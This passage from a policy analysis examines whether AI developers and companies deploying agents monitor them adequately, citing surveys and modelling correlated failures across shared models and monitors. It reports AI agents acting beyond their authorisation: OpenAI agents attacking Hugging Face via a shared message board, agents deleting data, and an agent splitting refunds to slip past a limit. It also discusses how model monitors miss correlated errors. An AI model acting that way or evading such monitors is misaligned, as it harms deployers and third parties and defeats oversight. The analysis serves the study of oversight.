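It is harder to tell whether developers acted voluntarily in 2026, because California's law was in force by then. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so OpenAI may have had a legal duty to slow Astra's development. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is probably far less than the delay cost OpenAI. Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, much vaguer document to comply with it. As a result, the pause commitment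 that Anthropic dropped in February had never been legally binding.

California's rule on reporting incidents may also have covered some of the summer's disclosures. OpenAI had other reasons to come forward. Hugging Face had already announced the breach and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. By 24 July, other AI executives were demanding a fuller explanation, as Fortune reported, and OpenAI promised a technical report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the finished report still left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

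Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of voluntary openness, because two of the victims had noticed nothing and might never have found out. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and hiding the incidents from investors could have seriously harmed the company if they came out later.

The law accounts for less of the monitoring itself. California lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, and does not require them to pause training or spend a set amount on checking their agents. Google DeepMind's plan and Anthropic's April effort also came before the July disclosures. These are the clearest cases in 2026 of developers acting mainly for their own reasons.

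### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have begun to let outsiders do some of the checking. After its incidents, Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, and allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators. In October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

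OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that the four groups publish independently, but that OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A careful developer can gain from letting an outsider see its records even if no law requires it, because buyers have more reason to believe an outsider who has seen them. They have more reason to trust the review when the outsider can publish bad news, so Anthropic's lack of a veto matters. But a developer that dislikes what its evaluators write can give them less access next time. METR's worry about discouraging future invitations shows that this risk can influence an evaluator even if nobody has threatened it. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for a regulator, so a bank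 cannot send them away.

### Why developers change slowly

Rohin Shah, who now leads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, explains slow progress without assuming bad incentives. In an interview Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025, Shah advised people who worry about AI to think of developers as apathetic rather than hostile. He believes the companies do care, and pointed out that DeepMind has long paid for a safety team it did not need to have. But a model like Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, answering quickly and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at any of the others, so a company can make only a few such changes at a time.

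The spending rule leaves out this limit. If ten safety measures would each save a developer more than they cost, but the developer can add only three to its next model, greater liability would mostly change which three it chose. To add more than three, the developer would have to hire more engineers or give up other improvements.

Shah added that filters outside the model are much easier to change than the model. OpenAI's response to the July incident fits this. By late August it had tightened its sandboxes, restricted internet access and expanded its monitoring, but much of its work on retraining models was still in progress. Anthropic's April effort, however, shows that a developer can change a lot at once if it stops work on new features. The limit therefore depends partly on how much the company is willing to delay. Shah was also speaking mainly about his own employer, and before any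 of the incidents became public.

Shah opposes binding safety commitments because the best methods keep changing. Two or three years earlier, many researchers had wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with the research. Many now want to remove that writing from the training data, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to avoid detection. A company that had promised to include it would be committed to a bad policy. He compared such promises to tying yourself to the mast, and Semafor reports that a member of Anthropic's board used the same image to defend the February change. The objection is convincing when a company promises to use a particular method. It is weaker against a promise to pause until safeguards are adequate, because the company can still choose which safeguards to use.

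Shah would rather see more effort go into expert oversight of the companies. He also advises outsiders who want a developer to adopt a safety measure to specify exactly what the developer would have to do, and to show that the change would not harm anything else the developer cares about.

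## What companies using AI have done

Most of the evidence on how companies monitor the AI agents they deploy comes from surveys, and companies that sell monitoring, security or advice pay for most of them. These sellers benefit if readers conclude that agents often misbehave and that few companies can stop them, so they have a reason to overcount incidents. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026) notes that most of the research the firm sees, including its own, finds security lagging behind the spread of agents. Some of the numbers are probably too optimistic, though, because managers tend to rate their own controls highly.

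### How many companies monitor their agents

New Relic sells *observability* software, which records what a company's other software is doing so that engineers can find faults. For its 2026 report, it surveyed 2,575 IT and engineering staff around the world. According to Under30CEO, 44% monitored their AI agents and 77% expected to do so within a year. *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026) reports that a quarter of organisations had put agents into production with no monitoring.

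The 44% is a share of all respondents, including those with no agents to monitor. If everyone who monitors agents also has them in production, about 69% of respondents run agents, and roughly 64% of that group monitor them.

However, a company could fairly tell New Relic that it monitors its agents even if it does very little monitoring or is still setting it up. In a survey by Elastic, another observability company, 85% of respondents planned to monitor their language models, but only 8% had finished setting this up. Another 36% were working on it, and 41% had not started.

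Survey respondents also report less oversight of AI systems when the questions are more specific. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% said they could see how AI systems reach their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that 94% of security and IT leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited agents to the access their work required.

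Monitoring is lacking partly because some companies have not made anyone clearly responsible for it. Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries. 87% called monitoring AI a priority, but 56% could not measure things like the quality of a model's answers. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that 38% of respondents worked at organisations that had not clearly decided who was responsible for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty was that another team was responsible. At a retailer with a refund agent, for example, the IT team might check that the agent is running while the refunds team assumes IT is also checking the refunds.

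Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) has the largest sample, 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries. About 21% said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte sells advice on AI, and "mature" is a matter of opinion. A bigger problem is that Deloitte ran the survey in August and September 2025, when only 23% of the companies used agents at least moderately, so many of the rest had little to govern.

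### How often agents go wrong

Salt Security, which sells security for AI agents and APIs, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals for *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026). Of the respondents, 49.8% reported a confirmed or suspected case in the past year of an agent taking an action that their organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize".

Respondents could answer yes even if an agent had only done a harmless task in a surprising way, but many of the cases were more serious. Of those who answered yes, 41.9% said an agent had changed or deleted data, or about a fifth of everyone surveyed.

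Only 17.5% of these companies could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly, and 64.5% would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what one agent had done the day before. Salt Security (2026) launched a product called Autonomous Defense fifteen days after the report, which ITmedia's *AIエージェントを「追えない、止められない」 約半数が経験する“暴走”、浮上する3つの盲点* (2026) dates to 13 October. The launch probably helps to explain why Salt asked the question, though it doesn't make the 17.5% wrong.

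Other surveys found very different incident rates. One is from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit. Rubrik, a data-security company, supported Economist Enterprise's (2026) survey of more than 800 business decision-makers. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff by 1Password, which sells password management.

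| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cequence Security | An agent acted outside its intended scope and did measurable damage | 29% |
| Help Net Security, on 1Password | A breach or security incident tied to automated accounts with too much access (developers who use agents) | 33% |
| Salt Security | An unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action, confirmed or suspected | 49.8% |
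| Cequence Security | An agent acted outside its intended scope, near misses included | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | An incident related to an agent | 65% |
| Economist Enterprise | A disruptive incident related to an agent | 98% |

The two lowest figures come from the questions limited to damage or security incidents, so they better indicate how many companies have suffered a real loss. Even these figures may be too high, because people whose companies have had such problems are more likely to answer a survey about them.

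None of the figures measures how often an individual agent misbehaves. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 60% of Salt's respondents run more than ten agents. If each agent had a 5% chance of an unintended action in a year, a company with 14 agents would have about a 51% chance of at least one. So the share of companies reporting incidents can rise as they deploy more agents, even if the agents improve.

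### Records instead of answers

Arrakis Security, another seller, examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days and 44% had not run for 180, but these agents still had their passwords and connections. Some agents are meant to run only every three months, so the 180-day figure is the better measure of neglect. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending a request the agents could not verify.

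This finding fits poorly with the spending rule, because a firm that followed the rule would switch off an agent that nobody uses. Doing so costs almost nothing and protects the company's own data. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says companies leave these agents on because, in most of them, nobody is responsible for the agent. Higher damages would not help much unless they led somebody to take charge of it. These companies are also customers of a security firm, so they may be more careful than most.

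Two other studies looked at the agents that companies can buy. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on the AI Risk Quadrant, which scored 100 agents and which the article describes as independent. It found that 37% kept good logs but had weak defences, so a company could work out afterwards what had happened but could not have prevented it. Another 38% could complete irreversible actions before any monitor was likely to respond. In an MIT study covered by Gizmodo, nine of 30 agents had no documentation of guardrails against harmful actions, and 23 offered no information about outside safety testing. These agents may still have safeguards, but buyers who want a safer agent have little information to help them choose.

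Weak defences were most common in coding agents and in agents that operate a computer as a person would. Eugene Neelou, who leads the AI Risk Quadrant, points out that staff often adopt these products without going through procurement or a compliance review. Many of the best-defended agents get their protection from business platforms that already had access rules and audits before AI.

### What companies do after an incident

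Companies act quickly when customers can see the fault, as Woolworths, Bunnings and Who Gives A Crap did with their AI assistants. The Bunnings case is encouraging because the company acted even though its assistant's wiring advice endangered other people as well as the customer. But the advice was public and easy to trace to Bunnings, so the case is weaker evidence of how companies respond to harms that are harder to see or trace.

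Failures inside a company can take longer to find. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed user and company data for two hours, even though Meta has far more engineers to watch its systems than most deployers. A network administrator at a mid-sized company told 1Password about a major outage that began when an agent kept using an expired credential. Finding the cause "took forever" because the company had almost no records of what its automated accounts did. At another mid-sized company, an agent with too much access took data from the wrong system, which led to inaccurate reports that staff needed a while to trace back to the agent.

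Both companies bore the loss themselves, so they already had a reason to keep better records. They seem not to have known how much poor records would cost them until something broke. Companies can correct this kind of mistake on their own, since an outage shows them how much money they can lose. Young estimates that the average organisation loses about $74 million a year to serious outages of all kinds.

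Companies have less opportunity to learn about harm to outsiders. In about 4% of the organisations that Cequence Security surveyed, the first sign of trouble came from a customer or outside partner. This may be because few failures reached anyone outside, or because the people affected didn't know an agent was involved or whom to tell.

### Why companies monitor, and whether rules matter

If most companies monitored their agents only to satisfy regulators, they would presumably monitor them less without regulation. According to Under30CEO, respondents in New Relic's report on financial services ranked security, governance, risk and compliance as their top reason to invest in observability, followed by AI applications. That ranking may be particular to finance. For the whole sample, Young calls AI the biggest single force and mentions the adoption of AI applications before pressure from security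 and governance.

The category also combines fear of theft with fear of failing an audit. A company worried about theft would buy monitoring even if no rule required it, whereas one worried about audits might not. When Deloitte asked about the two concerns separately, 73% of respondents were worried about data privacy or security, and 50% about legal, intellectual-property or regulatory compliance. Companies therefore seem somewhat more concerned about losing data than about breaking rules, although privacy law is one reason data leaks are expensive.

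Costly actions are better evidence of companies' incentives than stated concerns. In a spring survey of 327 security leaders by Salt Security (2026), 47% had delayed a release over concerns about the security of the interfaces that agents and other software use. Delays cost money, and no AI statute required these. But 62% of the 1,100 decision-makers in the permissions survey said they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. In the Economist Enterprise survey, 90% were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate them, which the researchers attribute to competitive pressure. These findings are compatible, since a company can easily delay a product for customers while rushing out a tool for its own staff.

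Finance offers a rough test of whether regulation leads companies to oversee AI, because its regulators already demand more than most. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to show they can withstand and recover from technology failures. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, told Help Net Security that finance is furthest ahead in deciding who is responsible for an AI agent, because British and Australian regulators expect a named person to be accountable.

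New Relic's figures don't show that lead in monitoring. The "run agents" row again adds the companies that monitor their agents to those that don't.

| | Financial services (278 people) | All respondents (2,575 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor their agents | 38% | 44% |
| Run agents with no monitoring | 22% | 25% |
| Run agents (estimated) | 60% | 69% |
| Share of those running agents that monitor them (estimated) | 63% | 64% |
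| Expect to monitor agents within a year | 75% | 77% |
| Average time to detect a serious outage | 35 minutes | 41 minutes |

Financial firms that run agents are about as likely to monitor them as other firms that run agents. They may simply have deployed fewer agents, which would also lower the risk. But the finance group had only 278 people, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

They detect and fix outages, an older problem, faster than other companies do. An hour of downtime costs them slightly less than it costs others ($1.69 million against $1.85 million), so larger losses don't explain the difference. Years of rules about resilience may have helped. If so, regulation can improve monitoring, but rules written for one kind of failure don't necessarily improve monitoring for another.

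### The market for monitoring products

The research firm Futurum finds that companies' observability budgets are rising in 2026 compared with 2025. Young says the average organisation now uses about five observability tools, up from four, probably because companies are buying narrow new products for AI.

Large software companies are buying or partnering with specialists. According to Splunk, Cisco acquired Galileo, whose technology tests agents' answers and blocks harmful ones, and built that technology into an agent-monitoring product. *Observability shifts as AI agents reshape operations* (Weston, 2026) reports that Dynatrace and Arize AI have combined application monitoring with the evaluation of AI systems. Investors have also funded safety specialists such as Goodfire. Apollo Research, one of the groups that assess OpenAI's models from inside the company, sells a monitoring product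 called Watcher. If Watcher sells well, deployers worried about ordinary mistakes could help pay for expertise in models that deceive their overseers.

These deals support the optimists, because they show that experienced software companies expect deployers to want monitoring even though most deployers have no AI-specific duty to buy it. But a large monitoring budget is poor evidence of careful oversight, for two reasons.

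Companies can spend more on monitoring AI agents without checking anything new, because agents produce more data. *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* (Dubie, 2026) cites Kamal Hathi, who runs Splunk, as saying that an agent in production emits four to five times as much data as an ordinary program. If a retailer pays £1,000 a month to store and process an ordinary program's records, and the price is proportional to volume, replacing the program with an agent would raise the bill to between £4,000 and £5,000. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports that half of the organisations in a survey had received a surprise bill this year. In the same survey, 57% spent more on observability than on the systems they were observing. Bills like these could lead companies to record less data.

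Much of the monitoring software that companies buy tracks cost and performance. Splunk (2026) is adding a tool called Tokenomics that compares each agent's spending with business results, so that managers can see which agents are worth their cost. A refund agent that answered instantly, never crashed and cost little would look excellent in such a tool, even if it paid refunds that customers weren't owed or refused ones that they were.

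Even a product meant to catch bad actions can miss them if it judges each one alone. In The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act*, Madhuri Chandoor, founder of the start-up PromptHalo, gives the example of an agent that gets around a refund limit by splitting one refund into several requests. With a limit of £100, three refunds of £90 would each pass. Chandoor recommends learning what an agent normally does and looking for departures from it, as banks do to catch fraud. This would catch a sudden run of £90 refunds, but might miss an agent that had split refunds from the start.

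### A lag or a lasting shortfall

Companies may just need time to close the gaps these surveys found. They adopted agents faster than they could update job descriptions, budgets and tools. Many of the gaps would cost little to close, and most companies say they intend to close them.

Their forecasts look too hopeful. New Relic found that the use of AI monitoring rose from 42% in 2024 (*Observability Forecast 2025 Report*, 2025) to 54% in 2025 (reported by longform.social). The forecast rise from 44% to 77% in a year would be nearly three times as fast. The 2026 figure for AI applications is only 47%, which would be a decline if the figures are comparable, but New Relic surveyed more people and may have changed the question. Nandakumara gives a reason to doubt the forecasts. Companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes" because restrictions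 might disrupt useful work.

Similarly, many companies connected to the internet in the 1990s with little protection against attacks, then spent heavily to catch up. According to the security company Mandiant, the median time intruders spent in a network before the victim learned of them fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 days in 2023. Some of the drop happened because criminals who demand a ransom have to announce themselves, but companies also got much better at detecting a threat that cost them money.

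Companies have faced outside pressure to protect personal data. From 2003, California required companies to notify people whose personal data had been stolen, and the other states eventually followed. From 2004, the big payment-card networks used contracts to impose a common security standard on shops that accept cards. Shops complied because few could afford to stop taking cards. AI developers could similarly require deployers to log what their agents do. But a deployer can often switch to another model, so the only developer to require this might lose customers.

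Cybersecurity improved more slowly where attacks harmed third parties. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and other household devices, many of which still had their factory passwords. That October, attackers used them to make sites such as Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many people. The devices kept working, so their owners had little reason to demand more secure ones and manufacturers had little reason to make them. The UK did not ban easily guessed default passwords on such products until 2024.

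The same split seems likely with AI agents. Deployers will probably learn to record what their agents do and remove unused ones, because outages and leaks will keep costing them money. There is much less reason to expect them to look for harm to other people, which these surveys hardly asked about. New Relic's next annual survey will partly test this prediction. If the share of companies monitoring agents grows by 12 points, as AI monitoring did in 2025, it will reach 56% instead of 77%. Either figure could include companies that monitor only whether an agent is running, such as a retailer that has never checked the refunds its agent issues.

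## Why failures in different companies can coincide

The surveys asked each company about its own agents, so they cannot show how many agents failed at the same time or for the same reason. Two retailers' refund agents might both start paying refunds that customers aren't owed in the same week, and there are three main ways this could happen:

- The retailers share a component. They may use the same model, cloud or monitoring tool, and a bad update to it affects both. A customer who finds a message that fools one agent can also use it on the other.
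- The retailers use different models, but the developers trained them in similar ways on much the same text, so both models fall for the same argument.
- One failure causes the other. A supplier's faulty agent sends both retailers false credit notes, for example, and their agents pay out on them.

A retailer can stop using a component it shares with other companies by changing suppliers. This helps less if the new supplier's model has the same faults, and it doesn't stop false credit notes.

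### Ten firms and one model

Suppose ten travel agencies each use an AI booking agent that has about a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

Now suppose that all ten agents run on one model, which has a 4% chance of failing, and that each agency's own software and data have a 1% chance. An agency avoids failure only if both hold up, so its risk is

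1 − 0.96 × 0.99 = 4.96%

This is still about 5%, but now all ten fail together at least 4% of the time.

| In a given year | Independent failures | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular agency fails | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 40% | 13% |
| Chance of three or more failures | 1.2% | 4% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 trillion | 4% |

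Years without any failure are more common with the shared model, which could make it look safer than it is. The model has about a two-in-three chance of going a decade without failing.

If a failure costs an agency £1 million, it expects to lose about £50,000 a year whether it uses the same model as the other agencies or an equally reliable one from another developer, so it has no reason to pay £10,000 more to switch. But suppose that when all ten agencies are down, nobody can rebook stranded travellers, and this does another £20 million of harm. If one agency switched, the chance of all ten failing would drop from 4% to 0.2%, saving about £760,000 a year on average, nearly all of it for travellers. Insurers would care more than the agency does, since they could face ten claims at once. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a whole economy in which firms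 likewise take the chance of a common loss as given.

An agency might have one selfish reason to differ from its rivals, because it could sell to their customers while they were down. But it would also sometimes fail alone, and its customers could then leave more easily because its rivals would still be open.

### How many firms share a supplier

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These figures are now a year old. At those shares, two dollars of spending picked at random would have about a 28% chance of going to the same developer. If ten firms each bought from one of these three developers, at least four would share a developer.

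Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, though the figure is not broken down by developer. Even if a company buys models from two developers, the models may run on the same cloud.

The outage of 19 July 2024 shows how a shared component can make many companies fail at once. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update to a program that watches computers for attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, but these included many at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Delta Air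 Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract with Delta limited CrowdStrike's liability to less than $10 million.

The program that failed was a monitoring tool, which customers had bought to make themselves safer. A monitor that can block AI agents' actions could fail in a similar way and stop the agents of every company that uses it.

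### Different models with the same faults

Buying from different developers gives less protection if their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions that mostly had more options. On questions that both models in a pair got wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time in the first set and about 13% in the second.

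Models from the same developer agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first set. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than an average pair. A company that buys the best model from each of two developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models from different developers make similar errors because the developers train on overlapping parts of the internet, adjust their models using people's ratings, and use the same basic design.

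Some of the agreement may come from the test questions. A wrong answer can be tempting to anyone, and the answer key can be wrong. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6% of the questions in the test behind Kim's first set contained errors. On such a question, two good models might both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so faulty questions would account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same answer, which could be a shared blind spot or a mistake in the key.

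Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms decided independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. With 20 different models, the figure was around 20%, much lower than with one model but still far higher than with independent decisions. Some of the rejected applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

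Similar mistakes are a particular problem when one model monitors another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark, without an answer key, the written answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 questions. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model. Yet when the same questions were multiple choice, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

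To find out whether judges favoured models like themselves, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy, since two good models will often agree because both are right. They used

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each answer.

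Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge other models, and all nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they allowed for accurate models deserving higher marks. They also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

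This could make a second monitor less useful. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 4% of harmful actions get past both. If the second monitor misses 60% of the actions that the first one missed, 12% get past both. The second monitor still helps, but three times as many harmful actions get through as the company would expect if it assumed the misses were independent. However, Goel and colleagues tested models that are now old, and marking exam answers is different from spotting a dangerous command.

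Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to tell which models fail separately. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and estimated how many patterns each pair of models shared by measuring how well a program could compress their answers together. After correcting for how often each character appeared, they compared the results with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167 and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Whether the answers had similar meanings made almost no difference.

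These scores understate any fault that nearly all models have, because the correction for chance discounts agreement on wrong answers that most models choose. Still, a company could use this method to compare possible monitors without access to their internals. Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing less similar models would make a system safer.

Taking a vote among models doesn't necessarily correct the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some of the models were also weaker than the best one, which would have lowered the vote's accuracy even if their mistakes had been unrelated.

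A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of independent opinions. If *n* models' errors have an average correlation of *r*, together they are worth

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68 when they answered forecasting questions, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, those three models are worth about 1.2.

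That second result probably overstates how similar the models' faults are. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 70% chance, they will have the same error whatever happens. Forecasters' errors are correlated partly because none of them can fully predict the outcome.

### When each firm gains from a shared algorithm

A shared algorithm can leave all its users worse off even if it never breaks down. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show this with a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

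If both firms use the algorithm, the second one to hire gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas with separate evaluators it often gets its own evaluator's first choice. The benefit of that independent opinion can outweigh the algorithm's extra accuracy. The table gives made-up scores for the average quality of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
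|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 67.5 | 66.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 69 | 67 |

Each firm hires better people with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both adopt it and each scores 67, although each would have scored 67.5 if neither had adopted it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if two conditions hold, some algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators has this effect, however good those evaluators are. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. Many standard models of rankings meet both conditions, but some do not.

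The losses in their examples are usually small. In one, the firms hire people who are about 4% less valuable, and in another, with three firms, the score falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg) proves that in a more general version, firms choosing for themselves achieve at least half of the best possible total. This holds for any number of firms and algorithms, provided every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A badly biased shared algorithm can break that condition, and then there may be no limit to the loss.

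Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that the danger is smaller than critics suppose (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They point out that human evaluators share biases too, such as overrating attractive candidates, so separate evaluators are less independent than the 2021 model assumes. A firm can also profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks, which gives it a reason to use something else.

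That reason to be different may have less effect if AI agents make the decisions. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people made more varied choices when they were paid to differ from one another, but language models' choices stayed about as similar as before. In the paper's own simulation of a freight market, AI agents also made very similar choices at first. How long this lasted depended on how the market worked, including how prices and ratings responded to the agents' choices.

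### How one failure spreads

An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) uses airline security to study how other firms' carelessness affects a firm's incentive to protect itself. When firms are identical, there are often two stable outcomes, one in which every firm invests in protection and one in which none does.

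The same could happen with AI agents that trade with one another. Suppose ten companies' agents exchange orders and invoices. Without monitoring, a company's own agent has a 10% chance a year of causing a £1 million disaster. Monitoring costs £60,000 a year and removes that risk, but it doesn't check what comes in from other companies. Each partner that has no monitoring has a separate 10% chance of passing on a problem that causes the same disaster. If a company can suffer the disaster only once a year, and *k* of its partners have no monitoring, then monitoring saves it an average of

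£100,000 × 0.9^*k*

If all nine partners monitor their agents, monitoring saves the company the full £100,000, so it pays for monitoring too. If none of them do, monitoring saves it only about £39,000, because a partner's agent will often cause the disaster anyway, so the company doesn't pay for it. The companies can therefore get stuck without monitoring, each expecting to lose about £650,000 a year, when they could all be safe for £60,000 each. If a regulator or a large customer persuaded five of them to start monitoring, the other five would follow, because monitoring would then save each of them about £66,000, more than it costs. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* concludes that governments may have to intervene in cases like this.

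The problem is much smaller if failures rarely spread. If the chance of a failure spreading from each partner were 1%, monitoring would save the company about £91,000 even if none of its partners did any monitoring, so the company would pay for it. But the saving would fall to about £37,000 if the company had 100 such partners, and AI agents could deal with many more companies than a person would.

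The argument also depends on the disaster happening only once, as with a plane crash. A retailer can lose money to its own agent one day and to a supplier's agent the next. When losses add up like this, a partner's carelessness doesn't make the retailer's own monitoring less valuable. If the monitoring also checks incoming orders and invoices, careless partners give the retailer more reason to buy it.

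Bad behaviour has already spread between AI agents inside one company, through the message board that OpenAI's agents used before they attacked Hugging Face. Those agents also had the same developer and similar training, so it is hard to say how much the messages contributed to the behaviour.

Failures can also spread through extra demand. ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had outages on 4 June 2024, and a common guess was that people who couldn't use ChatGPT had overloaded the other two. A company's backup model may be overloaded in the same way if thousands of other companies have chosen the same backup.

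### What a shared supplier does better

A developer with many customers can afford to test its model more thoroughly than any of them could alone, and it can fix a fault for all of them at once. Suppose this lowers the shared model's chance of failing from 4% to 1%. Each of the ten travel agencies then has about a 2% chance of failing instead of 5%, and the average number of failures falls from 0.5 a year to 0.2. At £1 million per failure, that saves an average of £300,000 a year.

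All ten would still fail together about 1% of the time. The shared supplier is better for society than ten independent ones unless a joint failure adds more than about £30 million to the agencies' own losses of £10 million. That seems unlikely if travellers only have to wait a day for a refund, but is easy to imagine if the ten firms are hospitals or payment companies.

Choosing more varied models can also mean using worse ones. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different developer, even though those models were more alike than models picked at random.

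Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every decision comes from one algorithm. They also suggest combining many algorithms into a single shared one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that all used the average of their ratings hired better people than firms that each used their own. But the errors in those ratings were independent. A combination can achieve much less when errors aren't independent, as the Colombian law test shows. Combining algorithms also costs more, because somebody has to build and maintain all of them.

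The system that delivers a fix to everyone can deliver a fault just as quickly, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage. A developer can reduce this danger by releasing each update to a few customers first. CrowdStrike began doing this after the outage for the kind of update that caused it. If one travel agency tries an update for a week and its agent fails, the other nine avoid that failure. This works only for faults that the update introduced and that appear quickly. The agency that goes first also takes a risk for the benefit of the other nine, so the developer may have to offer it a discount.

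## Whether market pressure holds when losses are shared

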